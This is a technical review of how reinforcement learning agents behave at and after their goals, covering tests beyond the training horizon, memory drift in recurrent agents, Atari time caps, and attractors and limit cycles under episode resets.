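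The trained agent attempted something more difficult. Its preference peaks at exactly 0.45, on the slope below the hilltop, and Nuijten and de Vries report that it tries to stop there instead of resting at the end of the track. On every step, Gym changes the velocity by

0.0015u − 0.0025 cos(3x)

where x is the position and u is the engine's force, between −1 and 1. At x = 0.45 the second term is about −0.00055, so the car stands still only if u is about 0.37. This balance is unstable. Slightly further right the slope is gentler, so the same force drives the car over the top, while slightly further left it is steeper and the car slides back. The agent has to correct its force continually, and its observations are noisy.

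An agent can rest at the end of the track without any control, and that end counts as the goal region, so an agent that ends up there by accident scores better than one that struggles to hold the position its objective prefers. The agent's results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 24 points across ten seeds. In runs of 100 episodes, more practice changed the share little, from 25% in the tenth episode to 28% over the last ten.

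The same paper tested the acrobot, a two-link pendulum that has to swing its tip above a line. Gym also ends this task at the first crossing. Without that ending, the trained agent had the tip above the line for 21% of the steps. It swung the tip over the line repeatedly but never balanced it there. By Gym's usual criterion of reaching the goal once, the agent succeeded with all ten seeds, but a random policy also meets that criterion in most episodes.

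For the pendulum and the cart-pole, Nuijten and de Vries required the system to be in the goal region for at least 80% of the last 100 steps. Their agent passed this stricter test with every seed. A pole could still pass while trembling, because the goal region extends 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) to either side of vertical.

### What it costs to teach stopping

A stop action is the simplest remedy if the task ends at the goal. It needs no extra sensors, and the agent can learn it like any other action. But the agent can't undo it, so a false stop loses the whole episode. The agent also learns nothing about staying in place, because the run ends when it stops.

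How the model is asked about stopping also matters. *C2Nav* (Zheng, Zhang and Liu, 2026) shows a vision-language model the current view and one from earlier on the route, and asks which fits the destination better. If the answer changes when the views are swapped, the robot doesn't stop. It can also remember a place where it decided against stopping and return there later. The robot succeeded in 31 of 100 episodes with this method, 21 when the model was asked directly whether it had arrived, and 29 with the whole stopping component removed. The component thus added only two successes, but replacing its comparison with the direct question lost ten. Comparing views takes extra model calls, and returning to an earlier place takes extra travel.

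Designers can train a completion detector to judge whether the agent has arrived, separately from the policy. Liu and colleagues trained one model to write text about visible objects and distance, and another to act on it. On unseen categories in the corrected benchmark, the pair succeeded in 69.6% of episodes and a policy without the text in 63.6%. A single model that wrote the text and then acted succeeded in 50.7%, so the text helped only when a separate model wrote it.

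The detector has to be trained on scenes in which people have labelled every object, and mistakes in its text still lower the system's score by 22 points compared with perfect text. In a test that supplied the correct distances, replacing the trained detector with a stronger one, GPT-6-Astra, raised success from 78.6% to 81.4%, but each step took at least nine seconds instead of one.

Completion checks can also make an agent too cautious to finish. Wei and colleagues gave one model a list of open requirements and a check after each action. Premature stops fell by 18.9 points, but 56.1% of episodes then used up their budget. Success rose substantially only after they added limits on exploration and retries, which brought it 18.8 points above the plain model while using 1.41 times as many tokens. In the managed workflow for GPT-6-Astra, tracking progress and checking for arrival used 80.2%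 of the input tokens. Ding and colleagues use a version that takes less compute, in which the model rewrites a to-do list at every step so that it doesn't stop before completing its instructions.

### What it costs to teach holding

If the agent has to remain at its goal, the designer can require a dwell time, so that an episode succeeds only after the agent has stayed for a set number of steps. In the four-cell corridor, suppose the episode ends with a reward of 1 once the agent has reached cell 4 and made one more move that leaves it there. The table's row for cell 4, which was untrained before, now gets values. "Right" is worth 1, and "left" is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 because the agent has to come back first, so the agent learns to stay.

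A long dwell time makes the reward harder to find. An agent that explores at random and has a 90% chance of remaining in the goal area on each step will stay for 50 steps in about one attempt in 200. At γ = 0.99, a delay of 50 steps also discounts the reward to about 61% of its value. The agent has to observe how long it has stayed, or it will confuse states that differ only in the count. The episode ends when the count is complete, so the agent isn't trained on what to do afterward, and proving that it will stay at the goal indefinitely requires other methods.

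Rewarding the agent for every step at the goal, without ending the episode there, removes that boundary. The algorithm must then bootstrap at time-outs, or it will undervalue staying. A brief departure also loses little reward. With a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, staying forever is worth 100, while stepping out and coming straight back is worth 99. An error of little more than 1% in the value network can therefore make the agent leave, and if this happens repeatedly, the agent keeps moving in and out of the goal. Shrinking the goal area doesn't change this difference. A lower discount factor widens it in relative terms but makes the agent more short-sighted. Long stays at the goal also use up training time, as in the cup-catching experiment by Eysenbach and colleagues, where the agent got too little practice at catching the ball.

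An agent that learns by imitation needs demonstrations that continue after the expert reaches the goal. If the expert holds its position for 80 frames after an 80-frame approach, half the data show it doing nothing. These frames take time to record and may teach the policy to freeze elsewhere. If the expert holds its position perfectly, the demonstrations also leave out the most useful examples, those of returning to the goal after drifting off.

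Evidence from route-following suggests that this omission matters. Karim and colleagues let their policy make mistakes, labelled the states it reached with the correct direction, and trained it on them. Success rose from 43.9% to 49.3%, while the same amount of extra training on states the expert had reached left it at 44.0%. The equivalent for holding would be to let the policy drift away from its goal and record the corrections. This requires an expert, or a program with access to the true state, that can supply the right action wherever the policy ends up.

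## Running a policy longer than it was trained

Training an agent to hold its goal covers only the length of an episode, so finding out what the policy does after that requires running it for longer. Pardo and colleagues' hopper kept going for a million steps, but many policies fail. When one does, a good test should help find the cause.

### A test procedure

Researchers who study long runs have used most parts of the following procedure:

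1. Freeze the network's weights, so that the policy can't recover by learning during the test.
2. Remove the time-out, the ending at success and the reset one at a time, and repeat the test after each change.
3. Run the policy for many multiples of its training horizon, the longest run it met in training.
4. Report performance for each window of time instead of one total.
5. Log the size of the agent's memory state, if it has one.
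6. Repeat the test with policies from several training seeds.

Each of the three removals in step 2 puts the policy in a different situation. Without the time-out, the policy continues from its current state. Without the ending at success, it has to act at its goal, which the corridor agent never did. Without the reset, it starts its next attempt wherever the last one finished. If performance collapses after all three are removed at once, nobody can tell which removal caused it.

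For an agent with memory, a reset usually returns the environment to a starting state and clears the memory. To separate these two effects, the tester can reset the environment as usual but carry the memory over, then repeat the run with the memory wiped at each reset. If only the first run deteriorates, the carried memory is the cause.

Some episode endings can't be removed without changing the task. For their tests without resets, Wan and colleagues used only environments in which the agent can get from almost any state to any other. The standard hopper doesn't qualify because it can't stand up after a fall, so it would spend the rest of a long run on the floor. They widened the range of the ant's leg joints so that it could right itself after flipping over. For a reaching arm, they moved the target every 50 steps without resetting the arm. This tests whether the arm can keep reaching new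 targets, but not whether it stays at a target that remains in place for more than 50 steps.

Scoring a run in windows is useful because the total can hide a collapse in performance. Suppose one agent earns a reward of 1 per step for 2,000 steps and nothing for the next 2,000, while another earns 0.5 per step for all 4,000. Both total 2,000. In windows of 500 steps, the first agent scores 500 in each of the first four windows and 0 in each of the last four, while the second scores 250 in every window. The first window often includes time spent searching or getting up to speed, so a fair test of decline compares later windows with one another.

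The "size" of a memory state can mean the storage it takes up or the magnitude of the numbers in it. If the state takes up more and more storage, the available storage eventually runs out. If the numbers keep growing, the network receives inputs unlike those in training, as happened with the swimming robot's drifting angle. Testing past the training horizon requires several seeds because training does not make two policies agree in situations that neither encountered in training, so policies with equal scores at the horizon may behave differently beyond it.

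Steady scores show that performance has lasted, but they don't identify the behavior the closed loop has settled into. Identifying that behavior requires other tools, such as Lyapunov exponents, which measure how fast nearby trajectories separate.

### Lifting the time cap in Atari games

An early study of time limits concerned Atari games, for years the standard test of deep reinforcement learning. Researchers stopped each game after a fixed amount of playing time, usually 5 or 30 minutes. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, argued against any cap and proposed a set of rules without one, called SABER. They tested Rainbow, a leading algorithm of the time that combines six improvements to deep Q-networks. Their scale runs from 0% for random play to 100% for the human world record:

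| Playing time allowed | Median over games | Mean over games | Games above the record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 14.86% | 0 |
| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 17.09% | 1 |
| No limit | 2.83% | 24.54% | 3 |

Removing the 30-minute cap raises the mean by 7.45 points, or about 432 points summed over the 58 games. A game that the agent can play forever counts as 200%, so two or three such games could account for nearly the whole rise. The median hardly changes, presumably because in most games the agent lost its last life well before the cap.

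SABER applies the same rules in training and testing, so these agents had also trained without a cap. The table therefore shows how much a cap changes a measured score, but not how an agent trained on five-minute games would play in the sixth minute.

In easy games such as Atlantis and Enduro, the agent never dies and its score grows roughly in proportion to the time allowed, so a 30-minute score is about six times a 5-minute one, whatever the quality of play. Three different algorithms had almost identical published scores on Atlantis and Video Pinball because they all reached the time limit. The best published score on Atlantis, 2,311,815, seemed impossible to reach in 30 minutes. Points per minute would have been a better measure for these games.

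Other agents learned to do nothing. In Pitfall and Tennis, random exploration brings far more penalties than rewards, so an agent scores better by doing nothing than by trying to play. A Tennis agent can avoid losing points by never serving, and without a cap on episode length its game never ends. The creators of the Atari environment had introduced the cap partly for such games. Toromanoff and colleagues replied that agents learn to do nothing even with a cap, and that the cap spoils the comparison on all the other games.

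Removing the cap also exposed a fault in the emulator, the program that imitates the Atari console. In BattleZone, play regularly reached a point from which the game could not end. More than 20 hours of random actions from there produced no reward and no game over. This also happened in Yar's Revenge, but less often. The researchers found the fault by chance and suspected that it affected other games too.

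One solution is to end an episode after five minutes (18,000 frames) without reward, and otherwise allow it to run for up to 100 hours. This lets a skilled agent keep playing but soon stops one that is idle or stuck.

This rule suits games in which good play keeps changing the score. It would be wrong for a robot that earns a reward for reaching a position and then has to stay there, because the rule would end the run after five minutes of holding still. It also fails to catch agents that collect small rewards in a loop. In Bank Heist, bonuses reappear when the agent changes level, and the agent collected the same one repeatedly until the game timed out. The researchers saw similar loops in four other games.

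Long games can also corrupt the score. When the score in Asterix reaches one million, the emulator issues a reward of minus one million and the count starts again. This made an agent that was playing almost perfectly appear to collapse, and a weaker agent could end up with a higher reported score. The error is easy to spot in a log of individual rewards, because no genuine reward in the 61 games fell below −1,000. If the score drops suddenly in a long run, it is worth checking the simulator before blaming the policy.

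### Similar at 500 steps, far apart at 4,000

In *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (October 2026), Wang, Xue and colleagues carried out most of the procedure above on agents with memory. They trained the agents on tasks of at most 500 steps, froze them and ran them for 4,000 steps.

The tasks hide information that the agent has to discover and remember. In Dark Key-to-Door, it searches a dark room of 8 × 8 cells for a key and then a door. After each attempt it returns to the start, while the key and the door stay in place, so an agent that remembers them can finish much faster. In MazeRunner, the agent has to reach three goals in order in a maze whose walls it can see only nearby, using scrambled controls. The study compared four main kinds of memory:

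- The full-history Transformer keeps a record of every step and can consult all of them.
- The GRU, a recurrent network, compresses the past into a fixed set of numbers and updates them at every step.
- Memo writes a short summary of every 32 steps and keeps all the summaries.
- Recurrent summary memory (RSM), the study's new design, keeps up to 32 recent steps and a single summary. When this buffer is full, it writes a new summary from the old one and the buffer, then clears the buffer.

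The researchers counted successes in each 500-step window, averaged over 256 unseen tasks and three seeds. The layout stayed the same throughout each run:

| Memory | Doors, first 500 steps | Doors, last 500 | Maze goals, first 500 steps | Maze goals, last 500 | Storage at 4,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RSM | 29.1 | 46.0 | 25.0 | 26.6 | 250 KB |
| GRU | 29.6 | 40.6 | 17.6 | 19.1 | 3 KB |
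| Full-history Transformer | 27.4 | 28.2 | 8.4 | 0.8 | 24.6 MB |
| Memo | 29.6 | 10.6 | 19.5 | 1.8 | 3.2 MB |

On Key-to-Door, the scores at the training horizon are too close to rank, but by the last window RSM opened more than four times as many doors as Memo. RSM's score rose from 29.1 to 46.0 mostly because the search for the key and the door takes up part of the first window. That search time also makes the Transformer's 28.2 look steadier than it was, since its rate had fallen from a higher level earlier in the run.

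In a single attempt on MazeRunner at the training horizon, Memo reached 86% of the goals on average, RSM 80%, the full-history Transformer 74% and the GRU 64%. Over the long run, the GRU held its level but Memo fell almost to zero, so their scores at the training horizon would have been a poor guide to which of the two to leave running.

A steady score doesn't always require good long-term memory. A version of RSM that discarded its summary every 32 steps reached 19.2 maze goals in the last window, about as many as the GRU, but it opened only 2.9 doors on Key-to-Door.

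### Looking for the cause

In training, a MazeRunner task ended at the third goal or after 500 steps. The long test restarted the agent in the same maze with its memory intact, which never happened in training. The Transformer reached 8.4 goals in the first 500 steps, a third of RSM's total, although it had nearly matched RSM in single attempts. This gap appeared within the 500-step training limit, so the length of the run can't fully explain it.

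Wang, Xue and colleagues therefore repeated the maze test and wiped each agent's memory at the start of every attempt. Memo then reached 21.1 goals in the first window and 22.2 in the last, which means the summaries it carried between attempts had caused its decline. Wiping lowered the final scores of RSM and the GRU to 22.2 and 15.7, so their memories were still helping after 4,000 steps.

The full-history Transformer declined from 3.6 goals to 0.7 even with its memory wiped, so accumulated history alone doesn't explain its failure. Another possible cause is the position label that a Transformer attaches to each record. A version limited to the last 40 records also collapsed in the long runs, where it received labels above 500 that never appeared in training. But those labels can't explain poor results within the first 500 steps, and the experiments don't establish the cause.

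Memo's decline also depended on whether the segments it summarised in training varied in length. The published version, which varies them, ended the Key-to-Door run at 10.6 doors, while a version with fixed 32-step segments ended it at 31.4.

RSM's way of updating its summary allowed a cleaner comparison. If Z_b is the summary the agent reads during segment b, and U_b is what the network writes at the end of that segment, the two update rules are

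overwriting: Z_{b+1} = U_b

adding: Z_{b+1} = Z_b + U_b

For a frozen network, each row of U_b has a length of at most ν. If the agent overwrites its summary at each update, the summary's length therefore never exceeds ν, however long the run. If the agent instead adds each update to the summary, the limit after b updates is the summary's initial length plus bν. A 500-step task involves 15 updates and a 4,000-step run involves 124, so this limit grows roughly eightfold.

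With the additive rule, the score on the repeated maze fell from 20.8 goals in the first window to 5.0 in the last. When the researchers wiped the memory at every attempt, the score stayed above 20. The additive summaries also drifted steadily in one direction and grew to tens of times the magnitude of RSM's. The first and last summaries pointed in opposite directions, but this adds little, because any steady drift would do the same once the average summary is subtracted, as it was here.

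The study doesn't establish that the drift caused the decline. The wiping test shows that something in the carried memory was responsible, but not which property. On Key-to-Door, the additive version ended at 45.2 doors, about the same as RSM, so adding to a memory doesn't ruin every long run.

Memory that helps an agent in one layout can hurt its performance in the next. In a further test, the researchers changed the Key-to-Door layout every 500 steps without clearing the memory. RSM opened a door in 34% of the later layouts (22% to 48% across seeds). The other agents that carried old memories managed at most 15%. The version that discarded its summary every 32 steps found a door in 72% of layouts but couldn't reuse what it had found.

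The study also transplanted summaries between tasks. On Key-to-Door, an agent given another task's summary was much more likely to go first to where that task's key had been. Two runs that look the same from outside can therefore continue differently, because the agent's memory also affects what it does.

### Memory states that training never produced

Work on language models offers a more general explanation for such failures. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (Buitrago Ruiz and Gu, 2025) studies models that, like the GRU, carry a fixed-size memory from one step to the next and compute each output from that memory and the current input. If every training sequence starts with an empty memory and stops after T steps, training covers only the memory states that arise within T steps. If the memory keeps changing after that, it enters states that the network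 never learned to use. The paper calls this the unexplored states hypothesis.

In one of its models, trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), the spread of the values in memory almost doubled by token 8,192. More training could make the problem worse. A model trained on 1,024-token sequences failed on longer ones only after training on at least 7.5 times the amount of text usually recommended for its size. The paper's explanation is that long training fits the network too closely to the early states.

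To test the hypothesis, the researchers trained models on sequences that started with the memory left over from a different sequence. Only 500 further training steps, about 0.1% of the original training, let models trained on sequences of 2,000 tokens handle 128,000. After this training, the values in the model's memory were larger than before at almost every position, yet it could handle the longer sequences. So a large memory state is not a fault in itself, and a log of its size is useful only when compared with the range that occurred in training. An agent could be trained in an equivalent way by starting some episodes with the memory from an earlier one, although these experiments covered only language models.

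One strange observation can also make a memory go wrong. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, trained agents with seven kinds of memory on simple video games. Each game had a version in which the current screen showed everything the agent needed. In those versions, screens from the first two thirds of an episode still had a marked effect on the agent's value estimates, though they should have had none. This happened in every game and with every kind of memory.

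The researchers then added noise to a single past frame in recordings of play. This changed the agent's later estimates and its preferred actions. A recurrent network can carry the effect of one bad frame far into the future, which the researchers call recurrent state contamination. Shuffling the first few observations had similar effects. Each of those frames was familiar and only their order was new, so the fault lay in the network's memory rather than in its image processing.

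A longer run gives such accidents more chances to happen. If an unusual observation occurs on one step in a thousand, a 500-step run has a 39% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰), and a 4,000-step run has a 98% chance. How much this matters depends on how quickly the observation's effect on the agent fades. Recordings can't show this, because the agent's altered actions don't change what it sees next. In a live run, those actions might return the agent to familiar situations or take it further from them.

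### Training on tasks that never end

Designers could also avoid the problem by training agents on endless tasks from the start. In *Memory Gym*, Pleines, Pallasch and colleagues (2023) made endless versions of three memory tasks and trained separate agents on the finite and endless versions. They compared a GRU with Transformer-XL, a Transformer that carries information between segments.

The best Transformer did better than the GRU on the finite version of a task called Mortar Mayhem, but the GRU did better on the endless version. In the finite version, the agent has to remember and carry out ten commands. The best Transformer completed all ten, and the GRU completed between 4.2 and 6.2, depending on the seed. In the endless version, the GRU carried out 115 commands on average at its best, and the Transformer about 17. The GRU also did better on the other two endless tasks, with about 24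 coins against the Transformer's 7 in one and 26 tiles against 20 in the other.

An agent that could manage 115 commands can't demonstrate it on a ten-command task, but length is only part of the reason for the reversal. The endless version starts with a single command and adds more as the agent succeeds, which makes it easier to learn. It also lets the agent work out old commands from its own past actions.

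Pleines and colleagues tried several explanations for the Transformer's low score. Larger networks and a longer memory window didn't close the gap. Training the network to predict the next correct position raised the average from 16 commands to as many as 36, and combining this with other changes raised it to 47. New ways of encoding time made no notable difference on average. These agents trained on long runs, so their results are little evidence of what a frozen policy does beyond its training horizon. But they show that a finite benchmark can give a higher score to the agent that is worse at long tasks.

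### A longer run is not a more distant goal

"Long-horizon" can refer to two different tests, and a policy that passes one may fail the other. Suppose a robot has learned to walk to targets up to 10 metres away. Sending it to a target 50 metres away tests it on a more distant goal, and the test ends when it arrives. Leaving it switched on after it reaches a target 5 metres away tests it on a longer run, to see what it does after arriving.

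Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the case of distant goals. Their policies receive a goal g as an input along with the current state s. Let d(s, g) be a measure of how long it takes to get from s to g. It need not be symmetric, since climbing a hill can take longer than coming down, but it must satisfy the triangle inequality

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g)

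for every intermediate state w. A policy generalises over the horizon if being optimal for all pairs with d(s, g) < c, for some short range c, implies that it is optimal for all pairs at any distance.

The proof relies on a property called planning invariance. A policy has this property if it takes the same action when aiming for a distant goal as when aiming for a waypoint on a shortest path to that goal. If such a policy is optimal for goals less than 10 steps away, it is also optimal for a goal 16 steps away. A waypoint 8 steps along a shortest path is within the original range, so the policy's action when aiming for it is optimal. The policy takes the same action when aiming for the distant goal, and that action is optimal there too because the waypoint lies on a shortest path. The same reasoning applies after each step and to any goal less than 20 steps away. Repeating the argument extends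 the range to 40 steps, then 80, and so on without limit.

The paper proves that a policy can have this property if it always takes the action that leaves the shortest distance to the goal, where distance obeys the triangle inequality. The proof also requires the policy to succeed over short distances everywhere. If the robot has never learned to cross one particular doorway, the proof fails for every route through it. The theorem covers new combinations of familiar starts and goals, but not unfamiliar states, which a policy can reach during a long run, as when the walking robot slowly veers towards a wall.

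Real policies also make errors, and these accumulate with each doubling. Myers and colleagues suppose that the success rate is multiplied by a factor η whenever the distance doubles. They add up success over all distances and call the total the policy's reach. Measured in units of the initial range, it is

1 + η + 2η² + 4η³ + … = 1 + η/(1 − 2η)

if η is below ½, and infinite otherwise. At η = 0.1, the reach is only 1.125. The best method in a simple navigation task had an η of about 0.8, so its reach is infinite by this definition. That sounds better than it is. At η = 0.8, success falls to 51% after three doublings and 11% after ten. The total is infinite only because the distances grow faster than the success rate shrinks.

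In a harder test, simulated four-legged robots trained on goals at most 10 metres away and then had to reach more distant ones. Methods designed around the triangle inequality kept more of their success than other methods did, but none generalised perfectly.

These results don't cover what the policy does after it reaches the goal. The theorem assumes that the policy behaves optimally over short distances, and an agent at its goal is at distance zero. The doubling argument starts from that assumption and extends it to longer distances, so it can't show that the assumption is true. The experiments measured how often agents reached their goals, not whether they stayed there.

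Training directly on distant goals also has a drawback. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, studied policies that learn from recordings. The usual method picks a state from later in a recording and treats it as the goal the agent was pursuing. The researchers varied how far ahead these goals lay. In the tests, a perfect planner always gave the policy nearby subgoals, so the immediate target never became harder to reach.

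Policies that only imitated the recorded actions became much worse at reaching nearby goals as their training goals got further away. Reinforcement learning reduced this decline, but how much depended on the training objective. The mix of goals also mattered, since some policies still performed well when they were trained on distant goals along with enough nearby ones.

The proposed explanation is that a distant goal carries less information about the next action. Suppose a robot arm has to move three cubes, and the recordings contain all six possible orders equally often. The final arrangement doesn't show which cube the arm moved first, which leaves log₂ 3 (about 1.58) bits of uncertainty, while the arrangement after the first move leaves none. A network trained mostly on final arrangements therefore gains little from using its goal input. Measurements supported this explanation: the policies'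 actions became less sensitive to the goal at every distance, including short ones.

Zhou and colleagues reduced the problem by training a separate policy on nearby goals. The main policy then learned to match both that policy's actions and how those actions change when the state changes slightly. This raised the success rate from 4% to 30% on the three-cube task and from 73% to 87% in a giant maze for the four-legged robot. With four cubes, the success rate was still only 3%.

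An agent that has to stay at its goal relies heavily on this short-range skill, because each small disturbance moves it a short distance away. Training it on distant goals to extend its range might therefore make it worse at staying at a goal. Zhou and colleagues measured success at reaching goals rather than staying at them, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

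## Judging whether the long-run behaviour is an attractor

A policy alone has no attractor for a long run to reach. An attractor is a property of a complete system, and a policy is only part of one until somebody specifies what happens when an episode ends.

The same policy can have different attractors depending on how the system handles the end of an episode. Researchers use three kinds of system. In the first, the end of an episode is an absorbing state. In the second, a reset follows every ending, so episodes repeat forever. In the third, the episode never ends or resets, and the policy keeps acting.

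### One corridor, three systems

Training never determined which action the agent takes in cell 4 of the four-cell corridor. We can compare this trained agent with one that flips a coin at every step to choose between left and right.

With an absorbing end, every finished episode stays in a single state, called "ended" here. The trained agent reaches it in three moves, and the coin-flipper reaches it in 12 on average. If the corridor also had a pit that ended the episode, an agent that fell in would finish in the same state. "Ended" is therefore a fixed point that attracts both successes and failures. Only a policy that never finishes an episode, such as one that always moves left, avoids it. In pole-balancing without a step limit, the best policies avoid it, because only a failure ends the attempt.

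When a reset moves the trained agent from cell 4 to cell 1 and counts as one step, the agent repeats a four-step cycle and spends a quarter of its time in each cell.

If each episode instead starts in cell 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, the shares change. Let π₁ to π₄ be the long-run shares of the four cells. The agent enters cell 1 only by a reset, and enters cells 2 and 3 either by a reset or from the cell to the left:

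π₁ = π₄/3, π₂ = π₁ + π₄/3, π₃ = π₂ + π₄/3, π₄ = π₃

The shares must add up to 1, so they are 1/9, 2/9, 3/9 and 3/9. The goal's share has risen from a quarter to a third because the episodes are shorter, although the policy is the same.

Without endings or resets, the untrained action in cell 4 determines whether the agent stays there or steps back and forth between cells 3 and 4 forever. Either behaviour is an attractor, because the agent ends up in it from any cell in the corridor. Moving the agent to another cell only delays this.

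| System | Trained agent | Coin-flipping agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absorbing end | "Ended" after 3 moves | "Ended" after 12 moves on average |
| Resets to cell 1 | Cycle 1, 2, 3, 4; a quarter of the time in each | Wanders; 6/13, 4/13, 2/13 and 1/13 of the time in cells 1 to 4 |
| No endings or resets | Stays in cell 4, or alternates between 3 and 4 | Wanders; a quarter of the time in each |

The trained agent with resets and the coin-flipper without resets both spend a quarter of their time in each cell, so you can't tell from long-run shares alone whether an agent has learned anything.

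### A steady state for every policy

Huang (2020) proves in *Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that when episodes repeat endlessly, every policy has exactly one stationary distribution. This is a probability distribution over states that stays the same after one more step.

The theorem has two conditions. First, every episode must start in the same way, regardless of how the previous one ended or what action the agent last took. Second, under every policy, episodes must end with probability 1 and have a finite average length. A step limit guarantees the second condition. Without a limit, pole-balancing fails it because a perfect policy never ends its episode, and the corridor fails it because of the agent that always moves left.

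The proof relies on episodes ending, because the agent can then get from any state the policy visits to any other by finishing its current episode and starting again. The average episode length is finite, so the average time to return to a state is too. A standard theorem on Markov chains then gives a unique stationary distribution, in which each state's probability is 1 divided by its average return time. In the corridor with three possible starts, an episode takes four, three or two steps including the reset, for an average of three, so the agent is in cell 4 a third of the time.

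A stationary distribution can exist without the process converging to it. Huang shows that the process converges if two possible episode lengths have no common factor above 1. With three possible starts, episodes can last three or four steps, which meets this condition. With a single start, the trained agent's optimal policy takes four steps in every episode, so its distribution never converges. An agent that starts in cell 1 is certain to be back there at step 1,000,000. The random policy, which flips a coin, can finish in four or five steps, so its distribution converges.

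Huang found the same differences in simulated robots. The hopper's distribution converged after about two average episode lengths, and the humanoid's after about 24. The half-cheetah's distribution kept fluctuating around its steady state without converging, which makes sense because only the step limit ends its episodes, so they all have the same length. Adding a random wait before each episode brought the humanoid and the half-cheetah to their steady states within about three average episode lengths. The wait leaves the policy's values unchanged, so Huang concludes that "episodicity means ergodicity". In an ergodic process, the distribution over states approaches the same steady state from any start.

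The theorem is useful for collecting training data because a program can wait for convergence and then treat each step as a sample from a known distribution. It also implies that a policy's reward per episode equals its average reward per step times the average episode length. For the corridor with three starts, this is 1/3 × 3 = 1.

But we can learn little from the theorem about what any one policy will do at its goal, because it holds for every policy, whether or not the policy pursues a goal. It holds for the coin-flipper and, with a step limit, for an agent that spends every episode against the left-hand wall. The agent returns because the reset brings it back, regardless of what it has learned.

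The shape of the distribution depends on the policy, but the resets limit what we can learn from it. In the corridor, the agent spends only one step at the goal per episode, so even if every episode started in cell 3, a perfect agent would be at the goal only half the time.

### Resets that nobody performs

In training, a program resets the environment after each episode, and Huang models that reset as a real step. *Average-DICE* (2025) instead assumes a restart after each episode only to define a stationary distribution, and notes that this restart "does not occur in practice".

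A more artificial version appears in theory that uses discounting. If visits to each state are weighted by the discount factor, so that later visits count less, the resulting distribution is the stationary distribution of a process that jumps back to the start with probability 1 − γ at every step. *Finite-Time Convergence and Regret Guarantees for Neural Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs* (2026) proves a version of this known identity, which *Deep SPI* also uses.

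For a corridor agent that stays in cell 4, the goal, this gives shares of 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and 0.729 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99 the goal's share would be 0.97, although the agent behaves identically. In both cases, the real agent is never returned to cell 1 at random moments. If a paper reports a policy's stationary distribution, it is worth checking which process the distribution belongs to.

A policy can also do its own resetting. *Online Markov Decision Processes with Terminal Law Constraints* (2026) studies systems that are never reset and calls a policy periodic if it returns the distribution over states and actions to the initial one at the end of each episode. A corridor agent that walked back to cell 1 after each visit to cell 4 would have a periodic policy with a six-step cycle. Unlike the four-step cycle, this one would continue without an external reset from cell 4 to cell 1.

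### Limit cycles in policies with memory

The strongest empirical claim about attractors in episodic agents comes from *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, February 2026), which reports that trained policies with memory settle into limit cycles. A limit cycle is an isolated repeating path, and the ones in this paper attract nearby trajectories.

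The experiments used three kinds of recurrent network, trained on mazes and arcade-style games. Some learned through PPO and others through evolution strategies, which try many random variations of a network and move towards those that score best. Each agent played the same maze or level several times in a row. When it reached the goal, the environment put it back at the start without resetting its memory.

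The researchers combine the environment's state s and the memory h into a single state (s, h). On most steps, both parts follow their ordinary rules. When an episode ends, s jumps back to the start and h carries over. Mathematicians call a system that mixes ordinary steps and jumps a hybrid system. Once an agent had learned its route through a new maze, its memory traced a closed loop, repeating in time with the episodes.

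To test whether the loop attracts nearby states, the researchers added random noise to the memory and continued the run. In most tasks, the memory soon returned to the same loop. In two games, Bossfight and Bigfish, it sometimes took much longer. They attribute this to moving enemies and prey, which make each episode different, so the agent's input doesn't repeat regularly.

They also ran pairs of trajectories that started a tiny distance apart. If δ₀ is the initial distance and δ_K the distance after K steps, their finite-time Lyapunov indicator is approximately

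λ = (1/K) ln(δ_K/δ₀)

A negative value means the trajectories came together, and a positive one means they separated. Over 1,000 steps, the values were concentrated below zero for trained networks and were above zero for untrained ones.

The size of the indicator matters as well as its sign. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (Li and Liu, 2025), an earlier study of similar mazes, reports a peak of about −0.004 for a trained network and +0.028 for a random one. At −0.004, a disturbance takes about 173 steps to halve. According to the same paper, mature cycles often have values between −0.1 and −0.4, at which halving takes two to seven steps. An agent in that range would recover from a disturbance within an episode, while an agent at −0.004 would carry it through many episodes.

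In a maze, if a change to the agent's memory is too small to alter any action, the agent walks the same path and receives the same observations. Testing with such a change measures only how the memory responds to a repeating input, not whether the agent would return to its route after a disturbance that sent it down another corridor.

### Would the cycle survive without resets?

Li and colleagues attribute the loops to a periodic drive. Each reset sends the agent down the same route, so the network repeatedly receives the same sequence of observations.

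Their theorem assumes that the input repeats every T steps and that each step multiplies the distance between any two memory states in some region by at most c, where c is below 1. One episode of T steps then multiplies the distance by at most cᵀ. With c = 0.9 and T = 20, at most about 12% of the initial distance remains after one episode. Under these assumptions, the region contains exactly one repeating memory path, and every other path in the region converges to it.

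Suppose the trained corridor agent's memory is a single number that halves at every step and then increases by 1 whenever the agent observes cell 1. With resets to cell 1, the memory settles into a limit cycle of 1.067, 0.533, 0.267 and 0.133 as the agent passes through the four cells. Any difference from these values shrinks by a factor of 16 in each episode. If the resets stop and the agent stays in cell 4, it never observes cell 1 again, and the memory decays to a fixed point at zero, even though the policy and its memory rule have not changed.

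The researchers deny that their cycles are a trivial result of resets. As evidence, they started a trained network from 100,000 random memory states and, each time, repeatedly fed it the observations recorded on a successful route. Most runs settled into repeating memory paths, but most of those paths would have produced the wrong actions and taken an agent off the route. The researchers call these paths "ghost orbits". Only a few clusters of paths reproduced the recorded actions, and they found such paths only in trained networks.

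This answers the objection that any network would show the same cycle if something kept resetting its environment, but it doesn't show whether the cycle would continue without resets. The researchers describe the periodic input from resets as necessary but not sufficient. They left tasks without episodes for later work, and expect such tasks to produce fixed points or chaos. In their mazes, the jump from the goal to the start closes the loop. Without it, the agent would have to find its own way back, and nothing in its training rewarded that.

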